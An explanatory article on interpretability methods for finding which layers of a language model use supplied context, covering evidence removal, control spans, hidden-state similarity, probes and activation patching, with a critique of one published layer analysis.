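# Finding the Layers Where a Language Model Uses Its Context by Removing the Evidence

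## What it means for a layer to use the context

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most such models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen or more layers of the same design, each adjusting the numbers it receives from the layer below. When a user puts a document before a question, the model can answer from the document only if information moves, at one or more layers, from the document's words to the point where the model produces the answer. To find those layers, researchers run the model with and without the passage that determines the answer and compare the numbers inside. This comparison is easy to run but harder to interpret, mostly because "this layer uses the context" can mean four different things.

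### From the passage to the answer

Suppose a prompt contains a line from a match report, "The final finished 2–1 and Real Madrid took the cup", followed by "Question: Which club won the final? Answer:", and the model's training text linked this cup mostly with Barcelona. *LFD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two clubs to illustrate how the upper layers may still push the answer towards Barcelona when the document gives Real Madrid. The words "Real Madrid" are the *evidence span*, the part of the supplied text that determines the correct answer. Deleting, masking or replacing them gives the *evidence-removed prompt*.

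The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, count four tokens for "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta. Each token gets a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value after a given layer is the token's *hidden state*. Leaving out a rescaling step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions:

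$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention block, Attn, takes in the vectors of token $i$ and of every token before it. It consists of several *heads*. Each head computes weights for those tokens that sum to one, multiplies each token's vector by its weight and by a learned matrix, and adds up the results. The *feed-forward block*, FFN (many papers call it the MLP), takes in only the vector of token $i$. So attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones.

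In the football prompt the *final prompt token* is the colon after "Answer". Its vector starts out as the vector for a colon, with or without Real Madrid in the passage. After the last layer the model multiplies that vector by an output matrix and turns the result into probabilities for the first token of the answer. If "Real" comes out on top because of the passage, attention must have brought something to the colon on the way up. (A measurement at this position covers only the start of the answer. "Real" also begins Real Betis.)

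A head might copy the club's name directly from "Madrid" to the colon, or one layer might copy it to the word "won" in the question and a later layer might copy it from there to the colon. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) used a fact that Llama 2 Chat 13B could not have known beforehand, the password of a president's laptop. It reports that the model held the information mainly in related tokens such as "password", and that attention then spread it to other tokens. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a "handoff", in which attention moves a subject's attributes to the last token at specific layers.

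Some recent models replace part of their ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that takes less compute and keeps a running summary of the text. Linear attention also moves information between positions. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that removing the first block of linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5-9B, which uses both kinds, destroyed the model's ability to look up an entry in its prompt. A search of only the ordinary attention layers would have missed that block.

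### Document or memory

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a search component finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. For example, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) fetched 30 Wikipedia passages per question, re-ranked them and gave the best five to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG.

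The same model can often answer with no passages, using *parametric knowledge* stored in its weights, the numbers fixed in training. This knowledge may be out of date, and Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with it. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) describes a line of work that treats feed-forward blocks as associative memories, in which a pattern in the incoming vector activates a stored vector that the block adds to the residual stream. This does not establish that feed-forward output is memory and attention output is context, because a feed-forward block works on whatever attention has just delivered. What it adds at the colon may well be a reworking of "Real Madrid" from the passage.

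Suppose the model answers "Real Madrid". It may have taken the name from the passage, or it might have given the same answer without it. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with documents, although one scores 0.10 without them and the other 0.50. To tell such systems apart, Xia scores the same questions under four conditions: no evidence, the full text, retrieved passages, and the supporting passages alone. This measures how much the evidence helps, but it does not locate the computation inside the model, and Xia does not claim that it does.

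A citation doesn't show that a model used the cited document either. Given a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" and cite the document whether it took the answer from there or recalled it and then found a document that matched. Wallat and colleagues tested for the second case. They took short phrases that Command R+ had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted them into other documents where they stated no fact. The model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when the document was random, and 57% of the time when the model had earlier judged it relevant without citing it. The 57% doesn't cleanly measure how often the model answers from memory, because pasting in a phrase also changes the model's input. Wallat and colleagues write that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

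Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on questions they had answered correctly from memory, this time with a misleading context in the prompt. Qwen got 8.2% of them right and mostly copied the wrong fact, while Llama got 12.0% right and mostly declined to answer. The context changed the output of both models.

### Four questions about a layer

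At which layers does the evidence change the internal state? To find out, one takes the hidden state of the same token, usually the final prompt token, on both prompts and compares the two vectors layer by layer. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. For the colon in the football prompt, it starts at 1 and falls once attention brings in information from anything the deletion changed. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so the difference between the two vectors can persist through later layers that contribute nothing to it. The difference may also come from the broken sentence that deleting "Real Madrid" leaves, rather than from information about the club.

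Whether a layer uses the context is a separate question from whether the club's name can be read out of the hidden state. The *logit lens* applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate vector to get the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Lincroft and colleagues show that, in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They warn that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never rank high.

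A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as which club a passage names, from a model's hidden states. Researchers train it on many prompts and then test it on new ones. High accuracy means that the hidden states contain the information in a form the classifier can extract. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the model also extracts the information.

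Attention gives a third answer. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) hides a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context, picks the eight heads that attend to it most when the context is short, and measures how much attention they send to it from the final query token. Another approach compares a head's whole attention distribution with and without the evidence, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$,

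$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is 0 when the distributions are identical, never exceeds $\log 2$, and stays the same if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, choose it for these properties and apply it to next-token probabilities instead of attention. Attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a small vector contributes very little to the output.

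The fourth question is where the output depends on the evidence, and answering it requires an intervention. *Activation patching* replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measures the change in output. Here one would run the evidence-removed prompt, replace the colon's hidden state at some layer with the one from the full prompt, and check whether "Real" becomes more likely relative to "Barcelona". If it does, that state carried enough of the evidence to shift the answer.

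All four can give different layers for the same prompt. In an invented example with a 32-layer model, a head at layer 12 copies the club's name from "Madrid" to "won", and another head at layer 17 copies it from "won" to the colon. The colon's hidden state hardly differs between the two prompts before layer 17, but differs clearly from that layer to the top. The logit lens first ranks "Real" highest at layer 22. The colon attends most strongly to "Madrid" at layer 20, but the head there adds almost nothing new. The feed-forward blocks from layer 27 up then push towards "Barcelona". The model prints "Barcelona", as it would have without the passage, so the chosen answer doesn't depend on the evidence at any layer, although its probability may have shifted.

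Real models show gaps of this kind. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for each layer to predict, from the last token's hidden state, which of 100 key-value pairs held the value the prompt asked for. At least one layer's probe was almost perfect even where the model answered wrongly. Part of this gap may arise because the probes recover the value's location, not the value itself. *Who Asks, Who Answers* cut off Qwen3.5-9B after a chosen layer and decoded from there. Retrieval stayed at chance until layer 19, though it depended on layers 0 to 2.

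In a vision transformer that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that what a probe can read and what affects the prediction can differ in both directions. A probe read the count accurately from the last layer's object tokens, but patching them had no effect. Patching some middle-layer tokens flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little from them. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found a similar gap over the course of training in the Pythia family of language models. A probe could read the target variable from step 1,000 onwards, but pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. That push is about the weakest intervention available, and stronger ones might have had an effect.

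We also need to specify what "the output" is. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) patched hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and measured whether the model preferred to open a citation or end the sentence. The hidden state at the answer token was not among those that affected this preference most. One state that did affect it was at the entity's name in the question, such as "Uganda", even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The layers that influence whether the model adds a citation may therefore differ from those that produce the answer.

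### Who needs which answer

People who build detectors for unsupported answers can use a signal that only correlates with use of the document, as long as the correlation holds on new questions and models, so readability may be enough for them. Designers of decoding methods, the procedures that turn a model's probabilities into text, want a layer whose readout favours the document's answer before later layers dilute it. Sun and colleagues combine the readout of one such layer with that of the last layer, and they judge their choice of layer by whether accuracy improves.

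Someone checking a citation needs to know whether the source caused the model to give its answer, as well as whether the source supports that answer. Li and colleagues call the causal relation *contributive* attribution and the supporting one *corroborative* attribution. *ProvenAI* (2026) likewise separately scores the correctness of the answer, the match between cited and expected documents, and the effect of removing a source. Only showing that the output depends on the source answers the causal question. Early evidence on citations is not reassuring, since van Dort and Heuss conclude that Llama's decision to cite relies heavily on matching the entity's name in the question with the same name in the document.

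## Building the prompts: what to remove and what to compare it with

Answering each of the four questions about a layer requires two prompts that differ in the evidence and, as far as possible, in nothing else. No edit changes only the evidence. For example, deleting "Real Madrid" from the match report also shortens the prompt and leaves a sentence in which the final, rather than a team, took the cup. The steps are therefore to choose suitable questions for the prompts, choose an edit whose side effects won't invalidate the later tests, and measure those side effects.

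### Choosing questions and marking the evidence

The first step is to ask the model each question without a document and record both its answer and the probability it gives to the correct one. If the model can already answer correctly, removing the evidence may change little, even though the model uses the document when it has one. Models can often answer without the evidence. Xia tested three models on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one document. With no evidence, they scored between 0.24 and 0.30 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1. On computer-generated questions, they scored below 0.01.

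Questions that offer a choice are the worst case, since "Which film was released earlier, A or B?" already contains the right answer. For each of Xia's models, nine or ten of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions showed no improvement in score even when the model was given only the supporting passages, and all of these were groups of comparison questions. Questions a model can already answer from memory are worth keeping in a separate group, because they show what the layers do when document and memory agree.

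The model must also answer correctly with the document. Xia measures how much of the available gain a full document delivers:

$$\frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{support}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $S$ is the score with the full text, with no evidence, or with the supporting passages alone. On computer-generated questions, the average for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.999 with 4,000 tokens of context to 0.163 with 32,000. A first experiment should use short documents, because at 32,000 tokens the model mostly fails to use the evidence and comparing layers would reveal little.

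The next step is to mark the evidence span. Searching the text for the answer finds candidates, but someone has to check them, because the match report may also mention that Real Madrid won the semi-final, which isn't the evidence needed. If the answer is "yes", the word usually doesn't appear in the passage at all. HotpotQA includes labels for the supporting facts, which saves work, but the labels can miss a second passage that supports the same answer.

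Then check that removing the span changes the answer. A model can keep the same top answer while becoming much less sure of it, so it is better to score one fixed answer $a$ on both prompts. For a document $C$, a question $q$ and a span $E$,

$$\text{drop}(E) = \log p(a \mid C, q) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus E, q)$$

where $C \setminus E$ is the document without the span. A drop of 0.69 means that the probability has halved. For an answer of several tokens, $p$ is the product of the token probabilities, so the drop covers the whole of "Real Madrid" and not just "Real".

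*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of drop to find the sentences that led a model to a given response, which also helps when a dataset has no labels. Removing each sentence in turn takes one run per sentence. ContextCite instead removes random subsets of sentences and fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences remain. Each sentence's weight is its score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the method can push most weights to zero, and 32 runs were enough for an example with 98 sentences.

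Keeping only questions with a large drop also favours prompts on which almost any edit would disrupt the model's output. The drop alone isn't enough to distinguish these from prompts on which the model relies on the removed evidence.

### Six kinds of removal

| Removal | What else it changes | What it permits later |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the span | Length and all later positions; often breaks the sentence; may make the model abstain | Comparing or patching states at the final prompt token |
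| Delete its sentence | More length, and any other facts in the sentence; usually stays fluent; abstention more likely | The same as deleting the span |
| Put in an omission marker | No positions, if padded to the same token count; reads oddly; hints that the answer is missing | Comparing and patching at any position, if padded |
| Block attention to the span | Neither text nor positions; creates a gap that training rarely included; may make the model abstain | Comparing and patching at later positions; blocking from a chosen layer onward |
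| Replace the answer with another of its type | No positions, if token counts match; stays fluent; little effect on abstention; adds evidence for another answer | Comparing and patching at any position, in both directions |
| Remove the whole document | Length, positions and the task itself; the model may abstain or answer from memory | Measuring parametric knowledge; a poor basis for locating layers |

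Activation patching needs matching positions in the two runs. After a deletion, the states at "Real" and "Madrid" have no counterpart, and the colon sits a few positions earlier. The colon is still the last token of both prompts, so its states can be compared. But the text before the deletion is now closer to the colon, and most current models take distance into account when they compute attention, so a little of any difference will come from that shift.

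Deleting the whole sentence avoids the broken grammar but also removes the score of the match, and a "They" at the start of the next sentence may then refer to a different team. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens of whole sentences and mention a placeholder as an alternative. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) replaced the evidence with an omission marker to test what a trained readout could recover without it.

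Blocking attention means setting to zero the weights that later tokens give to "Real" and "Madrid", and rescaling the rest so that they still sum to one. The block has to cover every later token, including those in the question, because if it covers only the colon, information about the name can still reach it through "won". Some models also have linear attention layers, which don't have these weights. The name can pass into those layers' running summary of the text, so they need a different kind of block.

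For patching, the best default is usually to replace the answer. In the football prompt, "Real Madrid" could become "Inter Milan" if the model's tokenizer splits both names into the same number of tokens. "Barcelona" would be a worse choice because it is the answer the model remembers, so the edit would change both what the document states and whether the document agrees with the model's memory.

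*CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) describes a procedure for making such edits, which are used to train small models. GPT-4o-mini first sorts the answer into one of five types: person, location, organisation, date or number. Questions with other kinds of answer are discarded. GPT-4o-mini then proposes a different answer of the same type and rewrites the passage as little as possible, replacing every occurrence of the old answer and any wording that depends on it grammatically. Finally, a score measures whether the model under study gives the new answer and whether the edited passage makes that answer more predictable. The second check matters because a model may be able to guess the new answer without reading the passage.

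Edits of this kind fail fairly often. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), each edit changed one claim in a multi-hop question's documents without changing the passage's title or unrelated content. An edit passed verification for 5,169 of 7,276 targets (71.0%). The checks also covered the written reasoning, so they were stricter than a layer comparison requires.

A replacement also allows a cleaner measure of the output. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, took 1,000 facts from training documents and had a model edit the supporting text, for example to make Albert Einstein's year of birth 1889 instead of 1879. They then computed

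$$\log p(\text{original}) - \log p(\text{counterfactual})$$

with no evidence, with the original evidence and with the edited evidence. If an edit merely makes the model less sure of every answer, both terms fall and much of the change cancels out.

A prompt edited by replacement still contains evidence, now for Inter Milan. A head that finds the winner's name and copies it to the colon does so on both prompts, so its attention hardly changes and only the vector it copies is different. Comparing attention patterns could therefore miss the head that carries the answer. Deleting the name or filling the gap with a marker would be more likely to expose it. Using one replacement and one removal on the same questions takes little extra work, and a layer that stands out under both is a better candidate than one that stands out under either alone.

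### Control removal and the corrected effect

Any edit disturbs the model somewhat. A *control removal* measures this disturbance by deleting a span that does not bear on the answer. For "Real Madrid", the control might be the name of the referee or the stadium. It should have the same number of tokens as the evidence, sit at a similar depth in the document and leave a similar grammatical gap, so deleting an adverb is a poor control for deleting a subject.

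Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in some measurement when span $S$ is removed in a given way. With evidence span $E$ and $K$ matched control spans $N_1, \dots, N_K$, the corrected effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{corr}} = \Delta(E) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta(N_k)$$

The measurement can be either the drop in the answer's log-probability, which gives one number per question, or one minus the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the colon, which gives one number per layer.

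Here is an example with invented numbers. Removing "Real Madrid" changes the colon's state by 0.12 at layer 18 and by 0.30 at layer 28, on the scale of one minus cosine similarity. From these two numbers alone, layer 28 looks like the place where the evidence matters most. Now remove three names that have nothing to do with the answer:

| Invented example | Evidence removed | Three controls | Mean of controls | Corrected effect |
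|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 | 0.12 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Layer 28 | 0.30 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Most of the change at layer 28 would occur whichever name was removed. The corrected effect is more than twice as large at layer 18 as at layer 28. The subtraction is only a rough correction because cosine similarity is not additive, and breaking the sentence and losing the club's name may push the vector in overlapping directions. One should therefore report the individual controls as well as their mean. If the evidence effect at a layer falls within the range of the controls, it gives no reason to single out that layer.

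The most careful version of this control comes from work on images. *Evidence-RL* (2026) trains models that take both pictures and text to answer from what the picture shows. It treats the labelled box around an object as the evidence region and draws three random boxes of the same area as controls. The overlap between a control and the evidence box, as a share of the area they cover together, may not exceed 5%. Inside each box it replaces the vectors that represent the image with the mean of neighbouring vectors, and it records the drop $s$ in the answer's log-likelihood. The final score is

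$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\text{evidence}} - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}} + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the control drops, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the corrected effect divided by the spread of the controls and squeezed between −1 and 1. Three controls give only a rough estimate of the spread, so for measuring layers the plain difference is probably easier to trust.

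On 500 counting questions, the evidence box caused a mean drop of 2.566, compared with 0.638 for the control boxes. But the evidence box had the larger effect in only 63.4% of the samples, so a minority with very large drops must account for much of the gap in the means. On questions about whether an object was present, the share was 55.0%, barely above chance. Averages over questions in text experiments can also hide that a minority of questions accounts for much of the effect.

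Two further checks in *Evidence-RL* carry over to text. The first recomputes the score with a random object's box in place of the evidence box. The mean score fell from 0.268 to 0.015, as it should if the score depends on choosing the right region. In text, one could treat a control span as the evidence. The second check runs the whole procedure on a blank image, where the share of counting questions with a larger evidence effect fell from 63.4% to 40.4%. In text, one could attach the question to an unrelated document.

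*Evidence-RL* also compared ways of filling the box. Neighbouring means gave the best discrimination, with an AUC of 0.669 (0.5 is chance), against 0.641 for zeros and 0.629 for random noise. The paper suggests this is because zeros also remove what any ordinary patch in that place would contribute, whereas a local mean keeps most of that contribution. The gaps are small, but they are consistent with the argument for using natural replacements rather than blanks in text.

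### When one removal is not enough

Suppose the match report has the headline "Real Madrid champions again" above the sentence about the final. Deleting the name from only one of these places doesn't change the answer, because the other copy is enough. Someone who tests one span at a time will conclude that the model ignored the document. A multi-hop question such as "In which city does the club that won the final play?" may instead need one passage for the winner and another for the city, so removing either can make the model answer incorrectly.

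Removing each span separately and then both together distinguishes the two cases. *CUE-R* (2026) did this with Qwen-3 8B on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. The F1 score fell by 0.205 without the first passage, by 0.186 without the second and by 0.493 without both, which is more than the sum of the single drops. For seven questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. This pattern fits substitutes better than *CUE-R*'s description of the passages as jointly necessary, since the model could do without either one as long as it had the other. The model may also have filled in the missing information from memory, which happens often on HotpotQA.

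Some scoring methods try to allow for several sources. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores a fixed answer with the full text, with no text and with each chunk left out in turn. It includes the average of the two largest drops because a claim can rest on several passages. This helps with multi-hop questions, but not when the text contains two full copies of the same fact, because both drops are then close to zero. *ContextCite* handles this case better because it removes random subsets of sentences. Each sentence is missing half the time, so both copies are missing in about a quarter of the runs. If the log-odds of the answer fall by $D$ only when both are gone, a plain linear fit gives each copy a weight of $D/2$. The fit gets the interaction wrong but still identifies both sentences.

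A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can create another copy of the evidence. If the reasoning already contains "Real Madrid", deleting the name from the document just before the answer leaves the copy in the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) therefore separates the two stages. In one condition, the model reasons and answers with the same reduced context. In another, it reasons with the supporting paragraphs, which are removed before it answers. For a layer comparison, the simplest solution is to have the model answer directly or to remove the evidence before the reasoning starts.

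Removing a span tests only whether it is *necessary*, meaning that the answer's probability falls without it. A span is *sufficient* if the probability stays high when the rest of the document is removed. Because "Real Madrid" appears twice, either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary. The question about the city requires both passages, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

*ContextCite* measured necessity: it removed the highest-scoring sentences and recorded the drop. It also came close to a sufficiency test, by keeping only those sentences and having the model answer again, which raised F1 on two question sets. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the pair into two explicit scores for training models to cite. The necessity score is the drop defined above. The sufficiency score is

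$$\text{hold}(E) = \log p(a \mid E, q) - \log p(a \mid C, q)$$

which is near zero when the span alone supports the answer as well as the full document does, and positive when the rest of the document was getting in the way. Chuang and colleagues add the two scores, so that the full-document term cancels and leaves $\log p(a \mid E, q) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus E, q)$. For choosing citations this is convenient. For building prompts it is better to keep them apart, because the sum can be near zero both for a redundant copy and for one of the two passages in the question about the city. For the copy, both scores are near zero. For the passage, a large drop cancels a strongly negative hold.

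A prompt that keeps only the evidence is much shorter than the original and shifts the token positions, so it is unsuitable for patching unless neutral text of the same length replaces what was removed. It is still useful for checking that the marked span is complete. In Xia's test on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.767 with the supporting passages alone and 0.733 with the full context, so those passages held nearly everything the model could use.

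### Adding and deleting text on the same failed question

*What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, August 2026) is a large-scale audit that starts from wrong answers and tests which edit to the retrieved text would correct them. The two edits are adding missing support and deleting paragraphs that don't support the answer. Each question runs with neither edit, with each one alone, and with both. The question, the order of the paragraphs and the model stay the same across the four runs.

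Du ran Qwen3-4B on 19,981 questions from HotpotQA and a similar multi-hop set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model got 8,273 right, and 11,105 of its failures met the conditions for the audit. Du selected 1,200 of these using a rule fixed in advance, and the model failed 1,190 of them again on a second run. In 600 of those 1,190, the retrieved text lacked some of the support, so all four combinations were possible. In the other 590, the text already had the support, so only deletion made sense. A paragraph counted as non-supporting only if it contained neither the answer nor a labelled supporting sentence, and a separate model that judges whether one text implies another found that it implied neither.

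Adding the missing support corrected 197 of 600 answers (32.8%), and deleting non-supporting paragraphs corrected 162 of 1,190 (13.6%). Some questions needed both edits. One question asked where the creator of the programme *Call for Help* works. The model answered "LockerGnome" both originally and with the support added, "TechTV" with the other paragraphs deleted, and the correct "TWiT.tv" only with both changes. In 64.6% of the failures, no combination helped.

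These edits also change the length of the prompt. Additions put in about 57 tokens, and deletions took out about 451. Du therefore ran matched sham edits on a separate sample. A sham addition put in the same number of blocks as the real one, but took them from other questions. A sham deletion replaced the non-supporting paragraphs with other material of the same length in the same positions. The real and sham prompts differed in length by less than 0.2 tokens on average. Compared with these shams, adding support corrected 22.3 percentage points more of the answers, and removing the non-supporting text corrected 10.1 points more. Because the samples differ, subtracting these figures from the raw rates of 32.8% and 13.6% does not show exactly how large the side effects are. But the content of the text clearly accounts for a good part of both results, and a raw rate without a sham would probably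 overstate the effect of that content.

Controls should come from text that neither supports the answer nor competes with it. The deletion result shows that text that doesn't support the answer isn't necessarily neutral, since removing it corrected about one failure in seven. If a control span is a distraction, such as a sentence about Barcelona winning last year, deleting it may make "Real Madrid" more likely. The control drop is then negative, and subtracting it makes the corrected effect too large.

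Du repeated the test on 600 of the questions with four models. Adding support corrected 33.4% of the eligible failures for Qwen3-4B, 29.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 21.5% for Gemma-3-4B and 10.2% for Mistral-7B. But on questions that both models in a pair had failed at first and that allowed all four combinations of edits, the two models showed the same pattern of successes only 54% to 69% of the time, depending on the pair. A set of prompts that passes every check for one model may therefore fail for another, so anyone comparing layers across models has to rerun the questions without a document, the test removals and the controls on each model.

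## Comparing hidden states and attention with and without the evidence

The comparison takes two runs of the model and gives one number per layer. Sun and colleagues used it to study an earlier finding that adding irrelevant documents to a prompt that already contains the answer sometimes makes a model more accurate. To see which layers the added documents affect, they measured how much each layer's output changed when they removed the evidence, first with no irrelevant documents in the prompt and then with up to twelve.

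### Measuring hidden-state similarity

The main experiment uses Llama2-7B, a 32-layer chat model from Meta, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Build a prompt from the question, one document that contains the answer, and $k$ irrelevant Wikipedia documents, where $k$ is 0, 4, 8 or 12.
2. Build a second prompt by deleting the answer-determining text from the document and leaving everything else as it was.
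3. Run the model on both prompts and save each layer's feed-forward output at the final prompt token.
4. For each layer, compute the cosine similarity of the two saved vectors.

Averaging over the questions then gives one curve across the layers for each value of $k$. For layer $l$, full prompt $P$ and evidence-removed prompt $\hat P$, the hidden-state similarity is

$$\text{SimHidden}_l(P,\hat P)=\cos\left(h_l(P),\,h_l(\hat P)\right)$$

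where $h_l$ is the saved vector.

Suppose a layer's output had only three numbers, $(2, 1, 2)$ with the evidence and $(2, 2, 1)$ without it. The dot product is $4 + 2 + 2 = 8$ and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the second vector were $(1, 2, -2)$, the dot product and the similarity would both be 0. If it were $(1, 0.5, 1)$, the similarity would be 1, because the vector would have the same direction as the first and half its length. Removing the evidence can therefore shrink a layer's output without lowering the hidden-state similarity.

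Anyone repeating the measurement also has to decide which vector to save. "Feed-forward output" can mean what the block adds to the residual stream, or the residual stream after the addition. Sun and colleagues write of feed-forward outputs, but they also call $h_l$ the layer's intermediate representation and say that differences accumulate in deeper layers, which fits the running sum better. The choice can greatly change the measured similarity. Suppose the residual stream before the block is $(10, 0)$ on both prompts, and the block adds $(1, 0)$ with the evidence and $(0, 1)$ without it. The two additions have a cosine similarity of 0, but the two sums, $(11, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$, have a similarity of 0.995 because most of each sum comes from the same starting vector. Saving both vectors takes almost no extra effort.

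### Results for four models

In Llama2-7B, the similarity stays relatively high in layers 1 to 14, falls steadily in layers 15 to 26, and rises by up to 0.1 in layers 27 to 32. Sun and colleagues found the same three ranges on HotpotQA. They then ran three more models on both datasets, without irrelevant documents, and found similarly shaped curves with different boundaries between the ranges. In the table, a percentage is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. The last column gives the layer where their attention measure, explained below, is highest.

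| Model | Layers | Similarity high | Similarity falling | Similarity rising | Attention peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 1–14 (to 44%) | 15–26 (to 81%) | 27–32 | 21 (66%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1–14 (to 44%) | 15–29 (to 91%) | 30–32 | 20 (63%) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 1–16 (to 53%) | 17–27 (to 90%) | 28–30 | 20 (67%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1–19 (to 53%) | 20–33 (to 92%) | 34–36 | 24 (67%) |

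The attention peaks are the most consistent across models, all at about two thirds of the depth, while the boundaries between layer ranges vary more. Applying Llama2-7B's range of layers 15 to 26 to Qwen3-8B would include five layers before the fall and miss the last seven layers of it. Converting the range to relative depth helps only partly, since 44% to 81% of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers is roughly layers 16 to 29, and the fall continues to layer 33. In every model except Llama2-7B, the rise takes up only the last three layers. Sun and colleagues give no numerical rule for where one range ends and the next begins, so another reader of the same curves might move a boundary by a layer or two.

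In Llama2-7B, removing the evidence lowered the similarity more when the prompt contained more irrelevant documents, especially when there were more than eight. Sun and colleagues conclude that some irrelevant text may make the model focus more on the evidence. The model's accuracy on Natural Questions does rise overall, from 57.5% with no irrelevant documents to 63.8% with twelve, although it dips to 55.6% with four.

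I'd expect the opposite pattern in a model that irrelevant text merely distracts. Mistral-7B looks like such a model, since its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.1% with twelve documents, but the similarity curves with irrelevant text cover only Llama2-7B. If Mistral-7B's similarity also fell further while its accuracy dropped, a lower similarity couldn't mean better use of the evidence. Another possible explanation is that the larger difference comes from the evidence-removed run, where the twelve other documents give the model many other things to respond to.

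### The three-stage reading

Sun and colleagues interpret the three ranges as three stages: the early layers model short stretches of text, the middle layers bring in information from the long context, and the late layers rely mainly on parametric knowledge. The decoding method in the second half of their study builds on this interpretation.

But they describe no control removal. Deleting the referee's name would also shorten the prompt and leave a broken sentence, and the similarity curve for that deletion might have the same three ranges. If so, the curve would show the depth at which any change to the document reaches the final prompt token. One more run per question, with a control removal, would settle this.

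The prompt wording is another problem. The example prompts that Sun and colleagues print for Natural Questions include an instruction to reply "NO-RES" if no document contains the answer. If the layer comparison used the same instruction, deleting the evidence changed the correct response from a name to a refusal. Some of the drop in the middle layers may then come from the model determining whether to answer. Replacing the answer with another name would avoid this.

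The averages probably also mix questions on which the model used the document with questions on which it didn't. Llama2-7B answered only 57.5% of Natural Questions correctly in the accuracy tests, and Sun and colleagues do not mention restricting the layer comparison to correctly answered questions. Separate curves for correct and wrong answers would be more informative than their average.

In the early layers, a high similarity at the final prompt token shows only that little information from the evidence has reached that token. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model is working on nearby words, and the information may already have moved to other tokens. In the earlier invented example, a head at layer 12 copied the club's name to "won", but the colon's state hardly changed until layer 17. The question comes after the document, so its tokens line up in the two prompts when counted from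 the end. One can therefore compute the same similarity at "won" and every other question token from the same two runs.

The claim about the late layers has the least support. This comparison includes no run without a document and no measure of how strongly a model favours the answer it remembers, so it doesn't measure parametric knowledge. It finds that two vectors become more alike again, which can happen for reasons unrelated to memory. Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that the late layers may be processing context they have already captured, which would be a way of using the document.

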